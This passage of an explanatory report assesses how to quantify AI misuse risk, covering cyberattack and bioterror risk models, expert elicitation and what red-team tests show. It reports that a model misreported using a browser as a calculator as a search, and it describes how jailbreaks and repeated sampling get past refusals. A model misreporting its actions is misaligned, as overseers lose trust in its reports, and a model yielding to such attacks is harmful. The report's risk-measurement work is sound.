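For small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI, 90% of the totals from the simulated specialists were between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, so the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. If the AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this time, which is reasonable given such wide ranges. They think the models are better suited to comparisons, such as which stage of an attack to defend first, but the artificial part of the two falls shows that comparisons can also be wrong.

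All nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, on the grounds that determined people can still get past most safeguards. To use one of these models for its own product, a developer would have to add a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets that access. Anthropic would have had to revise this factor when it discovered that some of its classifiers had been off for months.

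### An epidemic caused by one person

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies a simpler model to a much rarer event, a lone attacker causing an epidemic. In the model, the annual probability of such an epidemic is 0.15% (about one every 670 years) without the AI help in question and 1.0% (one every 100 years) with it. The increase means 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which GovAI values at about $100 billion.

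The summary figures don't include the number of deaths per epidemic, but we can calculate it from them. Dividing the 12,000 additional expected deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in probability (12,000 ÷ 0.0085) gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, assuming that AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. The result depends on this number as much as on the probabilities, since halving it would halve the expected deaths.

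An average of 1.4 million deaths is also consistent with very different beliefs about what an epidemic would look like. Suppose nine out of ten epidemics kill 10,000 people and the tenth kills 14 million. The average is still about 1.4 million, but if the worst kind of epidemic turned out to be impossible, the increase in expected deaths would drop from 12,000 a year to fewer than 80. An expert on lone attackers could agree with both of GovAI's probabilities and still not know whether the right figure was nearer 80 or 12,000.

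The rise to 1.0% is conditional on AI causing a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and on AI also enabling them to design worrying plans for an attack. The weapon-planning trial with Claude Opus 4 doesn't show whether a model meets these conditions, because nobody in it had to make a virus.

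A regulator who is unsure whether a new model meets the conditions should adjust the 1.0% to reflect that doubt. If she thought there was a 20% chance that it met them, and that otherwise the risk would stay at 0.15% a year, her estimate would be 0.2 × 1.0% + 0.8 × 0.15% = 0.32% a year. Safeguards would lower the risk further, while GovAI finds higher damages in scenarios where AI also helps to discover new viruses. Six subject specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar medians, though all of them were very uncertain.

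### Computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026) had more past events to draw on in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a later GovAI report. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, and they studied the kind that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data. They estimate that two worms in 2017 caused about $1 billion in damage (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya). Modest changes to the code could have raised the damage to something like $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours.

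Their model has three parts: how many actors are capable of launching such a worm, how willing they are, and how much damage it would do. They concentrate on capability because of what happened in 2017. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both worms had used them. This speed suggests that the hard part of making a worm is finding what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker high privileges and works on widely used software.

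Like the biological model, this one is conditional. It assumes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that anyone can download the AI without safeguards. Under those assumptions, expected damage from the first major worm of the year rises by roughly $1–10 billion. When Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters directly, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm in 2026 about tripled, and the median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The model's figure covers only the increase in damage from the first worm, so it is compatible with the survey's larger total. Each round of the survey had 17 to 21 people, so Halstead and Righetti regard their figures as guides to the order of magnitude.

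The condition may be met much sooner than the respondents expected. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, but both answered before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a dramatic improvement at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They did not think the condition had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would meet it. A developer that relied on the 2031 date could therefore be badly wrong about this year's risk, even if it accepted every number in the model.

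### How errors multiply

Suppose a researcher knows each of the four quantities in the formula to within a factor of 3, so that if the estimate is 30, the true value could be anywhere from 10 to 90. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of 3, their product is too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the errors add instead of multiplying, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. Four equal errors therefore combine to √4 = 2 times the size of one, so if each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9 in either direction. For the hospital, the $10.4 million would become a range of about $1.2 million to $94 million. If all the errors went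 in the same direction, the figure could be anywhere from $130,000 to $850 million.

Anthropic's range for novel weapons, 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, is what results if all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the same inputs would give a narrower range, about 1 in 170 to 1 in 6,000. The wider range may still be better, because one unknown could affect several inputs. For example, if these weapons are easier to make than Anthropic believes, more attempts will succeed, and more governments will presumably think an attempt worthwhile.

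When there are many parts, multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together gives an absurdly wide range. For the small-firm ransomware baseline, it runs from $29,000 to $16 billion a year. Monte Carlo simulation avoids this because it very rarely draws an extreme value for every factor at once. But its result is only as good as its assumption about which errors are correlated. Small errors in the same direction also compound over many steps, whether a developer makes them by accident or on purpose. For example, reducing each of ten inputs by 10% cuts the result by 65%.

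### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the chances of successive steps is correct only if each is the chance of passing that step for attackers who have already passed the earlier ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all hospitals have weak security and half have strong security. Each step of an attack has a 90% chance of success at a weak hospital and a 10% chance at a strong one. A specialist who considers any step by itself will correctly say that it succeeds 50% of the time. For a two-step attack, multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 41%, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably in a weak hospital. For ten steps, multiplying gives 0.1%, but the true figure is about 17%, almost 180 times as high.

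This may be the best reason to distrust a tiny probability that comes from a long chain of moderately unlikely steps. To address the problem, the cyber models use specialists' estimates of the chance of each stage given success in the one before. In the two-stage case, the right answer for the second stage would be 82%. But the specialists have to remember to reason this way at every stage, and someone who pictures a typical hospital will say 50%.

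The four factors can also depend on each other. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but their models leave this out, which makes the estimated increase in harm too small. The models also keep defences fixed while AI improves. This makes the estimate too large, because firms that lose a lot of money to criminals will presumably spend more on security. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

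Dependence occasionally makes an estimate more reliable. One way the researchers estimated attempts in the ransomware baseline was to divide the number of successful attacks per criminal by an assumed success rate of 10%. If the true rate is 5%, the calculation should have given twice as many attempts, but the expected number of successes would be the same. The two errors cancel because multiplying attempts by the success rate gives back the number of successful attacks, which somebody had counted. The researchers ultimately gave more weight to how many attacks a ten-person group could manage, which reduced this protection.

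### The scenarios nobody modelled

Leaving out a scenario can only lower the total, whereas an error in a factor can raise or lower it. The cyber researchers modelled nine scenarios out of hundreds of possible combinations, and they warn that the nine do not add up to the world's total cyber risk. The kind of network they use normally includes a "leak" term to allow for routes to harm that nobody has thought of, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

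None of the nine scenarios covers self-spreading computer worms. If AI met the condition that Halstead and Righetti set, worms would add $1–10 billion a year to expected damage, compared with a baseline of about $0.1 billion for small-firm ransomware. A regulator with excellent estimates for all nine scenarios could still miss the largest source of expected damage.

Choosing scenarios from past records makes omissions of this kind more likely, because the records don't include attacks that only became possible with AI. One possibility Murray and colleagues mention is that AI agents could use AI-driven worms to attack self-driving vehicles. They defend relying on past records by saying that novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. This argument is reasonable for a one-year estimate of ordinary cybercrime, where familiar attacks do most of the damage,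 but it is much weaker for catastrophes, because the worst cases may well be ones that have never happened.

### Whether more parts give a better answer

Dividing a factor into parts can make the estimate less accurate, because the errors in the parts combine. Suppose a specialist can estimate the chance of a successful attack as a whole to within a factor of 3. If she divides it into four independent steps, her estimate improves only if she knows each step to within a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If her errors all go in the same direction, she has to know each step to within a factor of about 1.3.

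Murray and colleagues give reasons to think that narrow questions are sometimes that much easier. Each part is more self-contained, specialists can connect it to a particular benchmark, and reviewers can see which part they disagree about. The falsified-inputs test, in which a specialist objected to all three altered probabilities, would have been impossible with a single overall figure. But the builders of a detailed model have to name specific routes, and they will miss some that a specialist would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Specialists may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the parts, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that any of them had in mind. The method also takes a lot of work. For the small-firm ransomware model, each specialist had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then go through them again in a second round.

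The researchers' rule for when to stop dividing steps seems sensible. They stop when there is good data on a step's outcome but not on how it comes about, or when choosing particular routes would add more error than it removes. For example, they estimate "getting in" as a single step for state hackers because the methods are varied and often secret.

Few studies have compared the two approaches on the same AI risk. Halstead and Righetti come closest. They used a three-part model and also asked about the total directly, and both methods gave a severalfold increase in risk. That is mildly reassuring, but the respondents had read an earlier version of the report before answering either kind of question, so the two sets of answers were not independent. A better test would ask one group about the parts and another about the total, using a type of attack common enough that both groups could compare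 their answers with what happened a year later.

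## How well do experts judge these probabilities?

When records are lacking, a risk model depends on the judgement of specialists. Often a small panel estimates how many criminal groups would attack a hospital, or how much a better chatbot would help an amateur grow a virus. Researchers have tested such panels for more than fifty years, mostly on subjects like volcanoes, fisheries and disease. They have found that how a panel is run affects its accuracy, and that most well-qualified people are poor at stating how unsure they are. The panels on AI misuse are newer, and nobody can yet check most of their answers.

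### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In the hospital example, a facilitator might ask ten specialists how many attacks will shut down a hospital next year. Each answers privately. The facilitator then shares the median (the middle answer) and the range covering the middle half of the answers, without names, and asks anyone outside that range to explain why. Everyone answers again. After two or three rounds the answers usually settle, and the final median becomes the panel's estimate.

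The anonymity is meant to stop the loudest person from deciding the result. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, observed that in ordinary meetings there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". He tested the method on university students, who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. Face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates worse more often than it improved them, while anonymous feedback usually improved them.

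Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the later comparisons and found that Delphi panels beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in one. Compared with a plain average of answers from people who never interacted, the panels did better in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two. The reasons that panellists exchange seem to matter more than the averages. In one experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw only their colleagues' reasons changed their answers less often than people who saw only the group average, but their changes were more likely to be improvements.

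Many of these experiments used students, so they are weak evidence about specialists. Rowe and Wright also cite research suggesting that experts are more useful for judging how things stand now than for predicting change. Estimating the probability that a new model will be misused requires both kinds of judgement.

The median is always at least as close to the true answer as half of the panel's answers are. But if all ten specialists give estimates that are too low by a factor of ten or more, the median will be too low by at least that much, and extra rounds won't necessarily reveal the error.

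SaferAI's panels on cyberattacks used a modified Delphi method called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts first study the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently. A facilitator runs the discussion but does not push for agreement. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organiser combines the second answers mathematically.

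In the IDEA protocol, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because those who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they set the limits. For quantities, they also state how confident they are that the range contains the true value. If an expert says "70%" on ten questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a field test on natural resource management in which pooled answers almost always outperformed those of individuals.

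### Giving the better judges more weight

Neither method tests how well individual panellists judge. Roger Cooke's "classical model" does, by mixing the questions of interest with calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that the calibration questions should come from the experts' own field, for example from a report about to appear. General-knowledge questions don't work, because a good score on them does not predict good judgement in the field.

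For each question, the expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form a 90% range. Over ten questions, an expert who judges uncertainty well should expect the truth to fall outside the range about once. Such an expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more times and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more.

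That chance is the expert's accuracy score. (The full method also checks how often the truth falls above and below the median.) The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff, and weights the others in proportion to the result.

Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions about last year's cyberattacks and then estimate the chance of an attack on a hospital. All the scores and estimates are invented. The cutoff is 0.05.

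| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Chance of hospital attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% | 12% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% | 4% |
| C | 5 | 0.0016 | 3 | 0.005 | 0% | 1% |

A plain average of the three estimates is 5.7%. The weighted estimate is 0.82 × 12% + 0.18 × 4%, or about 10.6%. The most confident expert was also the least accurate, so that expert's estimate gets no weight.

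The result is sensitive to luck. If B had missed two calibration questions about other attacks instead of three, B's accuracy score would have been 0.26, B's weight would have risen to 45%, and the panel's hospital estimate would have fallen by a fifth, to 8.4%.

### The evidence for weighting

Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies with 516 experts, of whom 383 scored below 0.05. If all of them had judged their uncertainty correctly, only about 26 would have scored that low by chance. Most studies still had at least one expert who passed.

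Reputation is a poor way to find experts who judge probabilities well. Colson and Cooke cite research in which specialists ranked one another, and the rankings matched experience and publications but not performance. They also describe a panel of nine specialists on invasive species in the Great Lakes, whose accuracy scores ran from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The method gave weight to only two of the nine. Weighting all nine equally produced similar median estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

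To test whether these differences were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If all members of a panel were equally skilled, the real panel's average accuracy would be expected to beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Showing that weighting improves the final estimate is harder, because the organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore split the calibration questions. For a study with ten questions, they calculated the weights from eight, scored the panel on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 splits. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the larger collection from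 2019.

A regulator has reason to discount that record somewhat. The score used to compare the methods multiplies accuracy by information. On unseen questions in the 49 studies, performance weighting was slightly less accurate than equal weighting, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54, but it won because its ranges were much narrower. Both accuracy scores are respectable, and a scientist might well prefer the narrower ranges. But an official deciding whether a catastrophic risk is below a limit relies on the upper end of the range, and an upper end that is too low could lead to a very serious mistake.

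The weights given to experts can also be unstable. A study of melting ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those eight ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on which questions the researchers held back.

Two earlier analyses held back one question at a time and found no significant advantage for weighting. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased, because removing a question shifts weight towards the experts who judged it badly. The objection seems sound, but Cooke devised the weighting method and co-wrote both favourable reviews, so an independent test on new studies would be valuable.

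### Two panels on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran SaferAI's pilot as a two-hour online workshop. They asked experts about one step of a criminal group's attack on a large company: creating and deploying malicious software. They told the experts that the group's chance of succeeding at this step was 25% without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty, and estimated the group's chance of success if each puzzle were the hardest an AI could solve.

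The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Of twenty invited experts, nine took part, two of them left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. The estimates for the harder puzzles therefore come from only five people.

Those five sat in two separate discussion groups, which disagreed. For the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave an average of 52% before discussion and the two in the other about 34%. After discussion, the experts within each group agreed more closely, but the group averages moved further apart, to 58% and 33%. The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from an AI that has it. The other group thought that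 tidy puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware. A regulator who had met only one group would have wrongly concluded that the experts agreed.

Discussion helped more on the easiest puzzle. One expert started at 75%, while everyone else was between 25% and 35%, and finished at 30%, probably because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding.

The pilot also departed from the advice of Hemming and colleagues, who recommend holding back background figures until after the first answer because people stay too close to any number they see. The researchers needed a baseline to measure an increase from, but the 25% figure may have kept the estimates low. The order of the puzzles may have pushed them up, since some participants said they felt drawn to raise their answer each time.

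SaferAI's larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gave its experts weeks instead of minutes to make their estimates. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack, than about the chance of passing each stage. They also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

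Part of this is arithmetic, because a probability of 50% can at most double, while the number of criminal groups could rise tenfold. Even so, better tests of whether an AI can break into a network would do little to settle how many people will try, or how much they will demand from each victim.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people might if they knew their view was unusual. Some did so consistently and others hardly at all, with correlations ranging from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaging 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Either answer could reflect a considered opinion, but a facilitator should at least have asked for the reasons.

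### Simulated experts

To save specialists' time, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts for the other eight scenarios. They tested this substitution on the ransomware scenario, which the human experts had also judged. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%, and so was their estimate of total risk.

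The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. One model playing five roles probably has less variety of opinion than five people, so a narrow range of estimates from such a panel is weak evidence that the answer is well known. The simulated experts were also sometimes inconsistent, estimating less harm from a more capable AI than from a weaker one even though the prompt said the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

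The comparison had no known answers, so we can't tell whether the humans or the model came closer to the truth. But a developer who replaced the human panel with a simulated one would have got a lower estimate that looked more certain. A regulator should want to know which kind of panel produced a filing, and could reasonably ask for a human check on the quantities in particular.

### Panels on epidemics and other catastrophes

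The reviewers of GovAI's biological model gave median estimates close to the model's own. But they had read a report that already contained an answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had made their estimates without seeing one.

Similar medians can also hide large differences. Suppose five reviewers put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10% (invented figures). The median is 1%, but the average is 2.9%. GovAI's figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the median gives 14,000 expected deaths a year and the average about 41,000. The choice depends on how much weight to give the reviewer who said 10%, and there is little basis for deciding that without calibration questions.

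In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked a much larger panel of 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks of all kinds over three Delphi rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They gave each of the 24 more than a 5% chance even with practical safeguards in place.

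These numbers are startling and hard to interpret. The scale's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. GovAI valued 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which would make the first threshold more than eighty times as severe as the second. An expert thinking of a pandemic and one thinking of a costly cyberattack could therefore both answer "10%" and mean very different things. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be equivalent.

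The risks also overlap. For example, an AI-designed pathogen could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%, but readers can't combine overlapping risks this way, so it isn't clear what overall chance the panel believed in.

For dangerous capabilities, the panel's average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average opinion. Surveying another thousand experts would narrow it, but wouldn't correct the average if the whole field is too pessimistic. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe the values as summaries of expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study's ranking of risks is probably more useful to a regulator than its percentages.

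Experts have already made one large shared error about AI, in the other direction. The people Halstead and Righetti surveyed about computer worms expected the critical hacking capability years later than now seems likely. An error about dates can make an estimate wrong even when every other judgement is right. GovAI's probabilities of an epidemic are 0.15% a year without the AI capability and 1.0% with it. Using these figures, a regulator who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI has already reached the dangerous level should put the risk at about 0.19% a year. If she raises the 5% to 50%, her estimate triples to about 0.58%.

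### Can anyone judge events below one per cent?

Good forecasters tend to stay good on similar questions. Hemming and colleagues report that past performance identified the most valuable experts in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. But estimating a 0.15% chance of an epidemic is very different from answering questions that resolve within months, and the usual tests of skill barely measure it.

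Cooke's method checks only the 5%, 50% and 95% points, so it can't show how well experts judge rarer events. Two experts could give the same three values for next year's hospital attacks, while one believes there is a 1% chance of a hundred attacks and the other believes it is 0.01%. If their three values matched on every question, they would earn identical accuracy scores however many questions they answered. An ordinary forecasting record can also miss errors in small probabilities. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of a hundred unrelated events whose true chance is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks right.

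The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. They have a strong case. People can have good reason to trust a probability if it is based on a count of similar past events or a well-tested theory, or if the person who states it has a good forecasting record. For an AI-assisted pandemic, there are no past cases to count, no theory predicts how often people will attempt one, and specialists have no record of forecasting such events. Colson and Cooke, who are much more optimistic about expert judgement in general, concede that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour.

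The argument is weaker for common crimes. Ransomware attacks happen every year, so a panel that estimated next year's total could learn fairly soon how far off it was. Even for rare events, a regulator that refuses to use a number still has to judge the risk, because approving a model without further safeguards assumes that the risk is acceptably small.

A very bad estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. GovAI puts the added harm in its scenario at about $100 billion a year. If that were too high by a factor of a thousand, the harm would still be $100 million a year, and a safeguard that removed most of the risk for $20 million would be worth having. But the same estimate couldn't be used to decide whether to block a model that brings its users $5 billion a year in benefits, because an error of that size would reverse the answer. The unreliability of these estimates is therefore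 a strong argument against expensive restrictions that rest mainly on a panel's number, but a much weaker one against cheap precautions.

Dividing a rare event into steps helps a little, because many of the steps have probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range in which researchers can test experts' accuracy. The product of the steps' probabilities could still be wrong, but a reviewer would at least know whether the people who estimated them were good at it.

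SaferAI's two panels and the panel of 272 all counted their members equally, without weighting them by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Developers' own trials could supply such questions. For example, Anthropic could have asked a panel to predict both groups' scores, with 90% ranges, before it published its weapon-planning trial. Developers run such trials and tests regularly, so a panel could have dozens of scored predictions within a year or two. An expert who was consistently wrong about how much AI helps people in a two-day exercise would be a poor choice to estimate how much it helps them over months in a laboratory, though the scores would not show that any expert can judge a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

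## What do red-team tests and usage records show about misuse rates?

Developers also have evidence that depends less on opinion. They red-team their models, which means people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, and they keep records of what their users do. Both give a regulator something to count, but for the most serious harms the count is often zero, which is easy to misread.

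### What a clean test proves

Suppose red-teamers make 3,000 attempts to get ransomware help from the model in the hospital example, and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1% per attempt, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be lower. Statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success.

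A rate of 0.1% sounds reassuring, but criminals may try often. If they make 2,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

The clean test is also consistent with a rate of zero, so on this evidence alone the yearly chance could be anywhere from 0% to 86%. Lowering the top of that range to 1% would take about 600,000 failed red-team attempts in a row. The developer may have good reasons to believe the rate is far below 0.1%, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test.

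One success in the 3,000 attempts would raise the bound only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The two results provide nearly the same evidence, though "no successful attacks" looks much better in a filing.

All these figures are for getting past the safeguards. A criminal who manages that still has to break into a hospital, so the chance of a shutdown is lower.

### When attackers are not like the testers

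The rule of three works only if the attempts are independent and the testers resemble the attackers. If the 3,000 attempts were really ten ideas, each reworded 300 times, they might provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and the bound after ten failures is 26%.

Differences in skill can distort the estimate even more. Suppose experts make 20 of the year's 2,000 criminal attempts and succeed 20% of the time, while the rest come from people who are no more skilled than the testers and never succeed. The chance that at least one attempt works is then 99%. Even if the testers failed 300,000 times, they would learn nothing about how often experts succeed.

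The number of jailbreaks found seems to depend on who does the testing. Thezvi gathered from Anthropic's August 2026 report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Without the institute, Anthropic would presumably have found fewer jailbreaks and had more confidence in its safeguards.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts, so a criminal's fifty-first attempt may have a better chance than the first. A developer could allow for this by counting whole campaigns instead of single attempts, but campaigns are expensive to imitate. Even sixty month-long test campaigns without a success would leave an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that a campaign succeeds.

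Finally, attackers share what works. At a rate of 0.1%, the criminals' 2,000 attempts should produce about two successes a year. But if a technique that works half the time were public on 10% of days, the lower end of the 10–20% ceiling Anthropic gave for highly effective universal jailbreaks, about 200 attempts would fall on those days and about 100 would succeed.

Red-team tests can also overstate misuse rates, because professional red-teamers are probably better at getting around refusals than most criminals, who may give up after one. But a few capable attackers can account for most of the risk, so the average criminal's lack of skill isn't very reassuring.

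### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without jailbreaks, and using a program to grade the answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

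| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Thousands of users making the same request once each have much the same effect as one person making it 10,000 times, which few people would do and which a company running its own model could notice. A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B with one answer per request would have seen five harmful answers and missed more than 200 other requests that could produce one. Harmless-looking changes in wording also changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise figure for one request is a poor guide to other requests.

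Angell and colleagues can estimate these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than they would need if they simply asked the model repeatedly. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful answers, and then weight each answer by how likely the real model is to give it compared with the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the real model gives it 0.01% of the time (invented figures), each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The method requires the exact probabilities that both versions assign to the words in each answer, which outside testers usually can't get for a commercial model.

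Angell and colleagues point out that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average.

### From a test sample to a full deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each question, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be tiny without being zero. They then looked at how the highest probability in a sample of questions rises as the sample grows.

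Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it falls by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a 0.2% chance, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a 1.7% chance. A developer that asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

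Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, the share was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A forecast of 0.2% would therefore usually mean that the true value is between 0.02% and 2%, which is rough but much more informative than "no failures found".

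The method accounts for sample size, but not for differences between testers and attackers. A Claude model wrote all the questions and did not adapt them to the answers it got. Jones and colleagues also assumed that questions in deployment would resemble those in the test, and they did not forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would be too expensive.

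### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has since tried to make the test resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model counted the replies that broke the rules, such as those with forbidden sexual content or lies about using a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same count on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates.

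The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Researchers expected that the model would use the web browser as a calculator and misreport this as a search in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but they found it in 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model, although they beat that assumption in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

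This is still the closest developers come to a weather forecaster's record, because they can publish a rate in advance and compare it with what happened. Outsiders can do a version of this too. Using a public collection of old chats instead of OpenAI's private ones raised the average error only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Replaying conversations is much less useful for catastrophic misuse. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, though it would happen about 100 times in a billion. The conversations also came only from users who let OpenAI train on their data, and they excluded temporary chats and all API traffic, so a careful criminal would probably not appear in the sample.

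Other researchers have studied the rarest events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models produce extremely harmful outputs, and tests its method on ten open-weight and two frontier models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To show by plain testing that a failure rate is at most 1 in a billion, a developer would need three billion attempts without a failure. The paper also proposes new proper scoring rules for such estimates. The Brier score would hardly distinguish between probabilities this small, since a forecaster who said 1 in a billion when the truth was 1 in 100,000 would lose only about 0.0000000001 points on average.

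### Models that recognise tests

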